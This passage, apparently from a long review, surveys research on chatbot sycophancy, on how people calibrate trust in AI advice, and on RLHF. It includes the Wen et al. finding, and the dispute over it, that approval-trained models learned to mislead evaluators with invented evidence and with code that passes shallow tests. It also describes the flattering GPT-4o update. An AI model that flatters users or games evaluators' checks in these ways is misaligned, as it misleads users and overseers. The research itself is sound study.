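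In the model, when the user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot mentions a finding that supports it 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot has two findings to choose from, and at least one of them supports the false opinion 64% of the time. When she voices the true opinion, at least one supports it 84% of the time. If π is 1 and the user is more than about 71% sure of the false answer, the next fact she hears is more likely than not to support it.

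The simulation also gives the chatbot only two findings per round to choose from. If it had ten, then more than 99% of the time it would have a true finding that supports the false opinion, and it would be almost as misleading as a chatbot that invents evidence. Far more than ten findings can be found online for most disputed questions, so a rule against false statements may protect people less than the simulation suggests.

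Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who has heard that chatbots can be sycophantic. She knows exactly how such a chatbot would choose its reports but not how often it does so. She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and in each round she updates her beliefs about both π and the original question. On average, she moves towards the truth when the chatbot is mostly honest, and stays near 50% when it is very sycophantic because she discovers that its reports are uninformative.

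Some warned users still became convinced of the false answer. This happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π, the chatbot's rate of flattery, was from 0.1 to 0.5. It became less common as π rose from 0.6, because the flattery was easy to detect. When a chatbot agrees with a user, either the user is right or the chatbot is flattering her, and if it flatters only occasionally, a run of agreement can look like honest evidence.

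But the remaining effect is small. PPC Land, a trade publication about digital advertising, points out that the charts for warned users run only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for unwarned users. Probability theory explains the low rate. A rational person with an accurate picture of the chatbot should be calibrated, so at most 1% of the beliefs she comes to hold with 99% confidence should be false. If she starts at 50%, she can therefore reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the chatbots she thought possible. The rate can be somewhat higher for some of those chatbots as long as it is lower for others.

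Chandra and colleagues compare the rational user's position with "Bayesian persuasion", a result the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty and that a judge convicts whenever guilt is more likely than not. A prosecutor designs an investigation that produces damning results for all 30 guilty defendants and for 29 innocent ones. The judge knows this, so when she sees a damning result, she correctly puts the chance of guilt at 30 in 59, or 51%, and convicts. She convicts 59 people, but would have convicted nobody without the investigation. The prosecutor has changed her decisions without making her miscalibrated.

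Even with a truthful chatbot and a warned user, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was 0.2 or more. A truthful chatbot also misled warned users more effectively than one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces than fabrications. They argue that even small increases matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, though the simulated rates are not estimates of how many users will become deluded.

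Warning users about sycophancy probably helps less in practice than in the model, because real users don't know exactly how a sycophantic chatbot selects its replies. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or welcomed it.

### Changing the assumptions

The user cannot gather evidence from the world between turns in either model. Suppose she can draw from the urn herself, B is true, and the chatbot has already brought her to 89% for A with its three reds. Ten draws of her own will typically include four reds and six blues, which lower her belief in A to 15%. A modest amount of outside evidence is therefore enough to correct her belief, provided she stops listening to the chatbot.

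If she keeps listening to the chatbot, her belief depends on the mix of its draws and her own. Suppose she starts again at 50% and the chatbot keeps drawing from A. After ten draws of her own, her belief in A would typically be 2%. If she also counts ten of the chatbot's draws as evidence, it would be 38%. If she counts twenty, it would be 95%, even though A is wrong and she has checked the urn ten times. Occasional checks may therefore fail to protect someone who treats the chatbot's unchecked answers as equally good evidence.

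Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a related conclusion with a model in which belief changes continuously. Let H be the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to a false belief, so that H is zero when she is undecided. If she has no initial bias either way, then

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H − kμ.

Here a combines how strongly the chatbot echoes her with how much she enjoys flattery, r is the strength of her own scepticism, and kμ is the strength of authentic outside evidence. Without outside evidence, she returns to being undecided if a is less than 2r, but if a is greater than 2r, indecision becomes unstable and she settles into confidence on one side or the other.

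With r = 0.5 and a = 2, a user who falls into the false belief settles at about 90% confidence. Outside evidence with a strength of 0.45 reduces this only to about 88%. Once the strength passes about 0.9, the confident false state disappears and she comes to believe the truth. In this model, someone in a spiral could seem unaffected by contrary evidence until there is enough of it, and then change her mind completely. If the chatbot also selects the outside evidence to suit her, the evidence strengthens the echo instead of opposing it.

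The equation's rule for how beliefs change is an assumption, not derived from rational updating, and the strengths in it don't correspond to any measured quantity. The idea of a two-way loop has some support. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted statistical models to real logs of delusional conversations, and a model in which the chatbot and the user influenced each other fitted significantly better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user.

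A user who correctly discounts the chatbot's answers avoids false certainty but learns nothing from them. If she knows that the chatbot's draws come from whichever hypothesis she names, then after naming A she expects 80% of them to be red whether A or B is true. Three red draws therefore leave her belief in A at 50%, which is calibrated but no more accurate than before. To become more accurate, she needs information that doesn't depend on her opinion.

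Real conversations also contain things these models leave out. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included estimating a tax bill, dividing money with a stranger and investing savings. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then had no chat, a few minutes' conversation with an ordinary chatbot, or a conversation with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning.

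People with opposite leanings moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although they should have moved further apart if they had taken that imbalance at face value. On questions with a correct answer, participants' errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, of whom 82.3% had predicted the opposite effect on choices. One possible explanation is that participants discounted the chatbot's agreeableness. Another is that they gave more weight to the remaining 38% of considerations because they had not already thought of them. Arguments differ from balls drawn from an urn because a person can recognise a good argument whatever the motives behind it.

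Sycophancy still had an effect. The chatbot with the extra instruction raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, and the movement towards the middle disappeared among people who used it. It also increased their certainty more than the ordinary chatbot did and reduced their errors less, though the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis. The models would predict a larger gain in certainty with a smaller gain in accuracy, but on average participants did not spiral. The experiment cannot rule out rare spirals, because an average could hide them and they might need conversations much longer than a few minutes.

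Consulting several sources helps only if they are independent of the user as well as of each other. If she tells three chatbots that she believes A, and all three draw their evidence from A, she receives three times as much biased evidence. She would do better to keep her hypothesis to herself, but people often reveal their hypotheses in how they phrase their questions. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people searched the internet for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and did not correct for the one-sided results.

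Ghosh and colleagues suggest that users can test for sycophancy by starting several separate chats in which they are uncertain but lean slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest. If the chatbot gives conflicting evidence to match, it may be sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann made a similar comparison by sending opening messages with opposite leanings for each of their 30 decisions. The ordinary chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when that consideration supported the stated leaning. A person weighing a job offer could do the same with two chats, leaning towards staying in one and towards leaving in the other. If the chatbot supported her leaning in both, she would know to discount both answers.

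## Experiments that give or withhold the correct answer

Batista and Griffiths's experiment gave participants no feedback. In other laboratory studies, researchers control how often an adviser is right, tell some participants the correct answer after each question, and test whether those participants come to rely on the adviser more appropriately.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) and *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) build on earlier research that found people trusting computers too little in some settings and too much in others. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which they called algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, which they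 called algorithm appreciation. The two findings are compatible if people start out trusting and lose trust when they see errors. But people can see an error only if something reveals it. Also, in most of this research the advice was a number or a choice between options, without the arguments a chatbot gives.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues wrote 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. They wanted hard questions, and in a trial run 90 students got 47% right.

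Each participant first answered all 30 questions alone and rated her confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. She then discussed five of them with a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue as persuasively as it could for an answer they had assigned, and allowed it to say false things. The participant knew only that she was talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

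The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It argued for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with the rest. These conversations covered two questions the participant had confidently got right and two she had confidently got wrong. The fifth conversation tested her on a question she had been very unsure about, and the adviser always argued against her answer. Whatever its record, the adviser was right on this question for about half of the participants.

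The 123 psychology students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser persuaded 95% of students when it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% when it had been right on two, and 61% when it had been wrong on all four. Experiment 2 was identical except that its 128 students never saw the correct answers. There the adviser persuaded 90%, 88% and 89%, so students were about as likely to be persuaded after four wrong answers as after four right ones.

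Feedback therefore changed how much people trusted the adviser, but by less than its record justified. Someone who initially thought every level of accuracy was equally likely would give the adviser a 5 in 6 chance of being right next time after four right answers, and a 1 in 6 chance after four wrong ones. In the second case, they should keep their own answer unless the new argument is very strong. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance because they were so unsure of their original answers, but the 61% who switched is still significantly higher.

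The students who followed this adviser noticed how bad it was. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often it said incorrect things at 5.6, compared with 3.0 for the adviser that had always been right. They rated its reliability at 2.5. But they couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had been told to mislead them.

Seeing the answers to the first four questions also did not keep people's confidence in line with their accuracy on the fifth. In Experiment 1, average confidence on that question rose from 21 before the conversation to 76 after it, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

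### The randomised replication

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in some relevant way. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. They also made the fifth question harder for the adviser by using the one that each student had most confidently answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95. The adviser therefore always argued for a wrong answer.

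Half of the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that marked one answer as correct, without reasons. The table gives the share of students who switched to the adviser's wrong answer on the fifth question.

| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
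| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

As before, the adviser's record mattered only when students learned the correct answers. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. After feedback on four errors, the adviser's success was no longer significantly above the roughly 3% expected by chance, even in conversation. Feedback worked better here than in Experiment 1, probably because these students had a firm, correct belief to return to.

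Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall (42% against 17%), but feedback affected both similarly. Students may have learned how often the adviser was right, as they might with any other cue, without forming a relationship with the chatbot.

The first column shows a drawback of feedback. When the adviser with a perfect record made its first mistake, on the fifth answer, it misled 67% of the students who had watched it succeed but only 38% of those who hadn't. The first group had good reason to trust it. To catch the mistake, they would have needed a way to check the fifth answer itself before committing to it.

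The participants in these three experiments were all students at one American university, averaged about 21 years old, and earned nothing extra for correct answers. The chatbot was also unusual because it defended whatever answer it was assigned. A chatbot that reaches a wrong answer on its own might be less persuasive, or more persuasive because it isn't limited to an assigned position.

### Human advisers and where trust starts

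Experiment 4 compared a chatbot, now GPT-5, with human advisers given the same instructions. The participants were American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37, and 263 of them received advice. All of them saw the correct answers. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. The fifth question was again one on which the participant was confident, but this time the participant was wrong in half the cases.

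Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. On the fifth question, a chatbot with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers with the same records, the figures were 51% and 45%, a much smaller gap.

Human advisers may have earned little credit for being right because they explained themselves badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended a true answer, compared with 5% for the chatbot. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The advisers were strangers arguing about subjects they might not know, so the result may not apply to human experts.

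In the first conversation, before it had a track record, the chatbot won over 83% of the participants who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four right answers it won over 90%, which was not a significant increase. In Experiment 2, where students got no feedback, persuasion did not change systematically over the five conversations. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained.

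There is strong evidence that errors reduce trust, but weaker evidence that successes don't increase it. A rate of 83% leaves little room for an increase, and most of the claims in those first conversations were true, compared with half in the fifth. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations in which true and false claims were equally likely, a perfect record raised the chatbot's success from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). A broader comparison that adjusted for truth gave a weaker result (p = 0.098). The gap between 38% and 67% in Experiment 3 also suggests that people can gain trust when they start from a firm belief.

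### What people can tell without feedback

People can sometimes tell a true answer from a false one without an outside check. In the first conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, the chatbot persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it defended a true answer, and 57% when it defended a false one. It had no track record yet, so the difference must have come from something in what it said.

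False answers may be harder to defend coherently, which would give students a clue that they are false. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The right answer is day 9, and when the chatbot had to argue for day 5, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations. A bare hint has no argument for students to judge. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, students without feedback accepted 81% of true claims and 48% of false ones in conversations where they had disagreed, but 25% of true hints and 32% of false ones.

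However, this signal is unreliable. In the first conversations of Experiment 3 without feedback, the gap was only 65% against 59%, which could be chance. When Jones and colleagues pooled all four experiments, the advantage of true claims was about 1 percentage point when a participant's confidence beforehand was 50, and 17 points when it was 90. People often consult a chatbot because they are unsure, which is when they are least able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

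Noticing a bad argument also did not make students more careful with the next one. In Experiment 2, students sided with the always-wrong adviser in only 53% of their early disagreements with it, compared with 83% for the always-right adviser. Yet they followed the two equally often on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough of their own answer to keep it, but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable until someone confirms it.

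Some factors associated with agreement had little to do with whether the chatbot was right. The odds of agreement were about 2.5 times as high when the chatbot's first message included flattery, but the experimenters did not vary flattery, so it may not have caused the agreement. Students who said they knew more about a subject gave more accurate first answers but were no harder to mislead. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

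Earlier studies had found that people can learn how good an adviser is without being told the answers. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments with 360 participants and computerised advisers. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, or when historical events happened, and later chose which of two advisers to hear from. Even without feedback, they could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, but they also favoured advisers who agreed with them. When one adviser was more accurate and the other agreed with them more often, participants with feedback overwhelmingly chose the more accurate one, while the choices of those without feedback varied widely.

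Using agreement as a guide can be reasonable. Suppose a person is right with probability a on questions with two possible answers, an adviser is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

In the dots task, people were right about 71% of the time. Someone with that accuracy would agree on about 63% of questions with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and on about 54% with one who is right 60% of the time. Over many questions, she could learn which adviser is better from how often she agrees with each.

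If a is 50%, the formula gives 50% for every adviser, so the user can't judge an adviser by how often it agrees with her. Jones and colleagues' participants were in this position, since they had got exactly half of the first four questions right, and the adviser agreed with them on half. This may be one reason they learned nothing without feedback, and people who know more about a subject might do better. The formula also fails if the adviser adapts its answers to the user's. An adviser that always agrees with her is right only as often as she is, but looks perfect if she judges it by agreement.

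*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process; 2026) also found no learning in the group as a whole when people received AI recommendations without explicit feedback. It proposes varying whether people are told the true answer, the AI's accuracy or their own accuracy, which would show what they need to know to adjust.

### Pay and feedback together

People in Shaw and Nave's experiments worked on seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind, and could choose whether to consult the chatbot. The chatbot, GPT-4o with hidden instructions, randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

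Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps reasoning about it. Cognitive surrender is narrower than oracle use. Someone who is convinced by a chatbot's argument after thinking hard about it has not surrendered, but she is still using the chatbot as an oracle if she makes no outside check. The experiments do not measure this difference well, because Shaw and Nave counted anyone who followed wrong advice as having surrendered, no matter how much she had thought about it.

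In Study 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, about a third without access to AI. Those with access opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People with access solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People without access solved 45.8%.

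Access to AI also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles. Their confidence therefore exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people working alone. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

Study 2 added a 30-second limit for each puzzle. The time limit made people less accurate, but there was no reliable evidence that it changed how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

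Study 3 had 450 participants recruited online. About half earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each answer whether it was right. The others got no feedback and no pay for accuracy. Everyone also solved one randomly placed puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
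| Overrode wrong advice after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with pay and feedback were much better at telling right advice from wrong than people with neither. They followed more of the right advice and overrode more than twice as much of the wrong advice. But they still followed most of the wrong advice, and when the chatbot was wrong, they were 19 points less accurate than without it. Averaged over right and wrong advice, they solved 63.3% of the puzzles with the chatbot, about the same as without it. People with no pay or feedback did benefit from the chatbot, solving 49.6% with it and 42.4% without it.

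Pay and feedback did not reliably change confidence, which averaged about 82% when the chatbot was available. If confidence was similar in both groups, overconfidence was about 33 points without pay and feedback and 19 points with them. In that case, the group with pay and feedback was better calibrated because it solved more puzzles, not because it was less confident.

Shaw and Nave always gave pay and feedback together, so their results cannot show which one caused the improvement. Pay may have made people think harder, and feedback may have taught them that the chatbot was unreliable or that their first thought about a puzzle was usually wrong. Accuracy without the chatbot rose by 22 points, which suggests that much of the improvement came from effort or wariness about the puzzles rather than from learning about the chatbot.

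Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, offer some evidence about the effect of money alone. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and offered advice from a language model that was almost always wrong about them. In one experiment, participants asked for advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions when no money was at stake, and on 4.5 when they gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. They answered 11% of questions correctly without money at stake and 16% with it. People without AI got about 28% right.

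In another of their experiments, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Money lowered confidence among people with AI only to 73.5, which was not a significant change. Money alone made people rely on bad advice a little less but did little to correct their confidence. Pay could have done more in Shaw and Nave's study because thinking harder about a puzzle can reveal that the chatbot's answer is wrong, but it can't reveal a detail in a film the person has never seen.

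The puzzles limit how far Shaw and Nave's results apply. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people already found tempting, so its advice often matched their mistaken intuition. People might catch more errors if a chatbot's mistakes differed from their own.

### When deference pays

Shaw and Nave do not regard cognitive surrender as inherently irrational, since deferring to a system that is usually better can be the best policy. Their Study 1 figures show roughly how accurate the chatbot needs to be. If it is right on a share q of the puzzles, people with access solve an average of

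71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) percent.

This equals the 45.8% that people solve alone when q = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or about 0.36. The chatbot therefore raises average accuracy when it is right on more than about 36% of the puzzles.

The threshold is so low because people often fail these puzzles on their own. Wrong advice often replaced an answer that would have been wrong anyway, so it lowered accuracy by only 14 points, while right advice raised it by 25. The people in Study 3 who received pay and feedback solved more puzzles on their own, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 53% for them. Both figures assume that people would treat the chatbot the same way whatever its accuracy, but Shaw and Nave tested only a chatbot that was right about half the time.

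Many chatbots would meet either threshold on many questions. Marcoccia and colleagues chose film questions meant to be hard for language models, but when they tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were often right on all but the hardest question. People who defer to such a system without checking will often do better on average than people who don't use it.

But relying on a chatbot can improve people's accuracy even when their reliance isn't calibrated. The people in Study 1 followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. By the formula, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would raise their accuracy by 21 points. If the chatbot's accuracy fell to 30%, perhaps because they had moved to a subject it handled badly, using it would lower their accuracy by about 2 points, and without an outside check they might never notice the change.

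The same figures can be used to estimate how much people could gain by recognising wrong advice. If they kept the full benefit of right advice but did as well as they would alone whenever the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy would rise from 51% to 58% with a chatbot that is right half the time. With one that is right 90% of the time, it would rise only from 67% to 68%. People therefore lose less on average by blindly trusting a better chatbot. This is a good argument for deferring on trivial questions, but averaging gives every error the same weight, and one wrong answer about a drug dose could matter more than hundreds of right answers to puzzles.

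### How much feedback people need

Everyone who received feedback in these experiments got it immediately, from a source they had no reason to doubt. Jones and colleagues point out that real-world feedback is often late, ambiguous or missing.

The advisers were also easier to tell apart than real chatbots are. Suppose a user starts with no idea whether an adviser is right 90% of the time or 10%. Two right answers in a row would make the higher figure 81 times as likely as the lower one. But if a chatbot might be right either 90% or 80% of the time, she would typically need feedback on about 80 answers to reach odds of just 20 to 1.

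Even with more feedback, people may not make the best use of advice. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were more accurate than the participant and some were less accurate, while others differed mainly in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. In the first experiment, participants worked with each adviser for 54 rounds and saw the correct direction after every round.

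Participants adjusted to the different advisers, which generally made them more accurate. But they fell well short of what a Bayesian calculation could have achieved with the same information, especially with the best advisers, mainly because they gave their own judgement too much weight. In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants how accurate the participants themselves and each adviser were, but they still made the same errors. The advisers gave only an estimate and a confidence rating, without reasons. This may explain why participants relied on them too little, while Jones and colleagues' students readily followed a chatbot that argued for its answers.

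## Experiments on people judging answers without an outside check

When nobody tells a person the right answer, she has to judge a chatbot's answers herself. Companies face much the same problem when they train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This teaches the chatbot to give answers that people approve of, which are sometimes wrong.

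### Models trained on approval

Suppose a share c of a model's answers are right, and people approve a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The model's approval rate is

tc + f(1 − c).

Training can raise the approval rate by making more answers right, which raises c, or by making wrong answers more convincing, which raises f. Suppose half the answers are right, and people approve 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an approval rate of 55%. Making 60% of the answers right would raise the rate to 58%, while making wrong answers as convincing as right ones would raise it to 70%. If people can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, t equals f and greater accuracy doesn't raise the approval rate.

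Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, 10 students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

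The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One predicted how earlier evaluators had judged similar arguments, and the other predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

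| | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from earlier evaluators | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, yet evaluators approved more of their answers. In the first row, evaluators ended up making more errors than they would have by tossing a coin. Carelessness does not seem to explain this, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

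Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Similarly, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote before training, but afterwards some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set. The programming evaluators' tests were an outside check, but they covered too little.

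Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with a classifier applied to a model's internal activity. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, the method scored 99.3% at finding flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained a model to insert. It did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval.

### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the reading experiment produced much of the effect. The code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input did not include the stories. The model therefore usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward models could not identify it, so training could reward little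 except a plausible argument.

After Chandna and colleagues repaired these faults in the Chatbot Arena version and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the missing text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. This suggests that the original result also depended on the older model or on other details. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human evaluation.

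The programming result is harder to dismiss. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect on programming. In a reply included in the post, Wen's team says that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

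The human results still stand, since evaluators who had the passage did approve more wrong answers after training. But they are weaker evidence about RLHF in general than was claimed in the original study. The repaired reward model could compare an answer with the story. This widens the gap between t and f in the formula above, so being right became a good way to earn reward. Training on approval seems most likely to mislead people when the raters have little evidence. Experiments with small models and faulty inputs cannot show how large the effect is in commercial chatbots.

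### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval has misled people in commercial products, though they attribute this to ratings from users rather than paid annotators. A prominent example is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The company says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

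The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was not an independent check, because it measured much the same thing that the new reward had trained the model to produce.

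OpenAI changed several things at once and gave no figures, so its account does not show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice eventually disappoints people, but it would help less with advice about leaving a job, because people may never learn that the decision was bad.

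Preference data may also push models towards agreement without any such update. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a reward model can learn to favour agreement when raters prefer answers that accept their premises. Training against that reward model then makes the AI more likely to accept premises, even false ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that preference data can overweight sounding supportive or confident relative to being accurate or suitably uncertain.

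### Training on answers that can be checked

A sound and complete check approves every right answer and no wrong one, so t is 1, f is 0 and the reward equals the model's accuracy, however eloquent its answers are. Wen and colleagues tried such a check by rewarding the reading model only when it chose the right answer, and the programming model only when its program passed all the tests, an average of 34 per problem.

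Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that people approved increased much less than it had under the original rewards. On the reading task, evaluators often said they were unsure. The model's explanations there were generally unconvincing, because the training had done nothing to improve them. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. This comparison covered only 160 questions from each task, but it suggests that the choice of reward affects users' judgement as well as the model's accuracy. In programming, the two rewards differed only in how many tests a program had to pass, so the coverage of the check made a large difference.

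An outside check can therefore help the programmer in two ways. Her tests catch the chatbot's mistakes, and developers can use similar tests to train it to make fewer. Neither she nor the developers have such a test for the question about her job, so they have to rely more on whether people like the answer. So models may be least reliable on questions where users have the most trouble noticing mistakes.

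This is still an inference. To confirm it, researchers would need questions that have known answers but that users find hard to check. Commercial training also mixes several rewards. OpenAI says the things it considers include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Skill learned on checkable tasks could also carry over to other questions, but users could not safely assume this from the chatbot's record on code.

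### Sources, passages and explanations

People without an outside check might judge an AI system's answers better if the system also gave them supporting information. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information in an experiment with 162 adults in the United States. Participants read answers, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were plausible but false ones that the researchers had used a model to write. Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect and did not learn whether they were right.

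One group had the whole article. Another had the three paragraphs that a standard search method selected as the best match for the answer. A third had an explanation written by a language model. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it seemed correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. For some of the false answers, the AI instead explained why the answer was wrong.

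| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The share of wrong answers caught follows from the two rows above it. If 30% of all answers are wrong and people accept a share y of those, the share of correct judgements minus the share of answers accepted is 0.3 − 0.6y. For the whole article this difference is 0.142, so y is about 26% and people caught the other 74%.

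People with explanations caught far fewer wrong answers than people with the whole article (a gap of 1.18 standard deviations) or the paragraphs (1.78), both very large effects. But they also rejected very few right answers, so the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = 0.08). They were about as confident as everyone else, averaging 4.2 out of 5. As in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people were not less confident when they missed more errors.

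If people judged 100 such answers, 30 of them wrong, they would accept about 18 of the wrong answers after reading the explanations, about 8 after reading the whole article and about 6 after reading the paragraphs. Reading the article would take roughly 34 minutes longer than reading the explanations. Reading the paragraphs would take only about 13 minutes longer than reading the explanations, but people would also reject about 10 more right answers.

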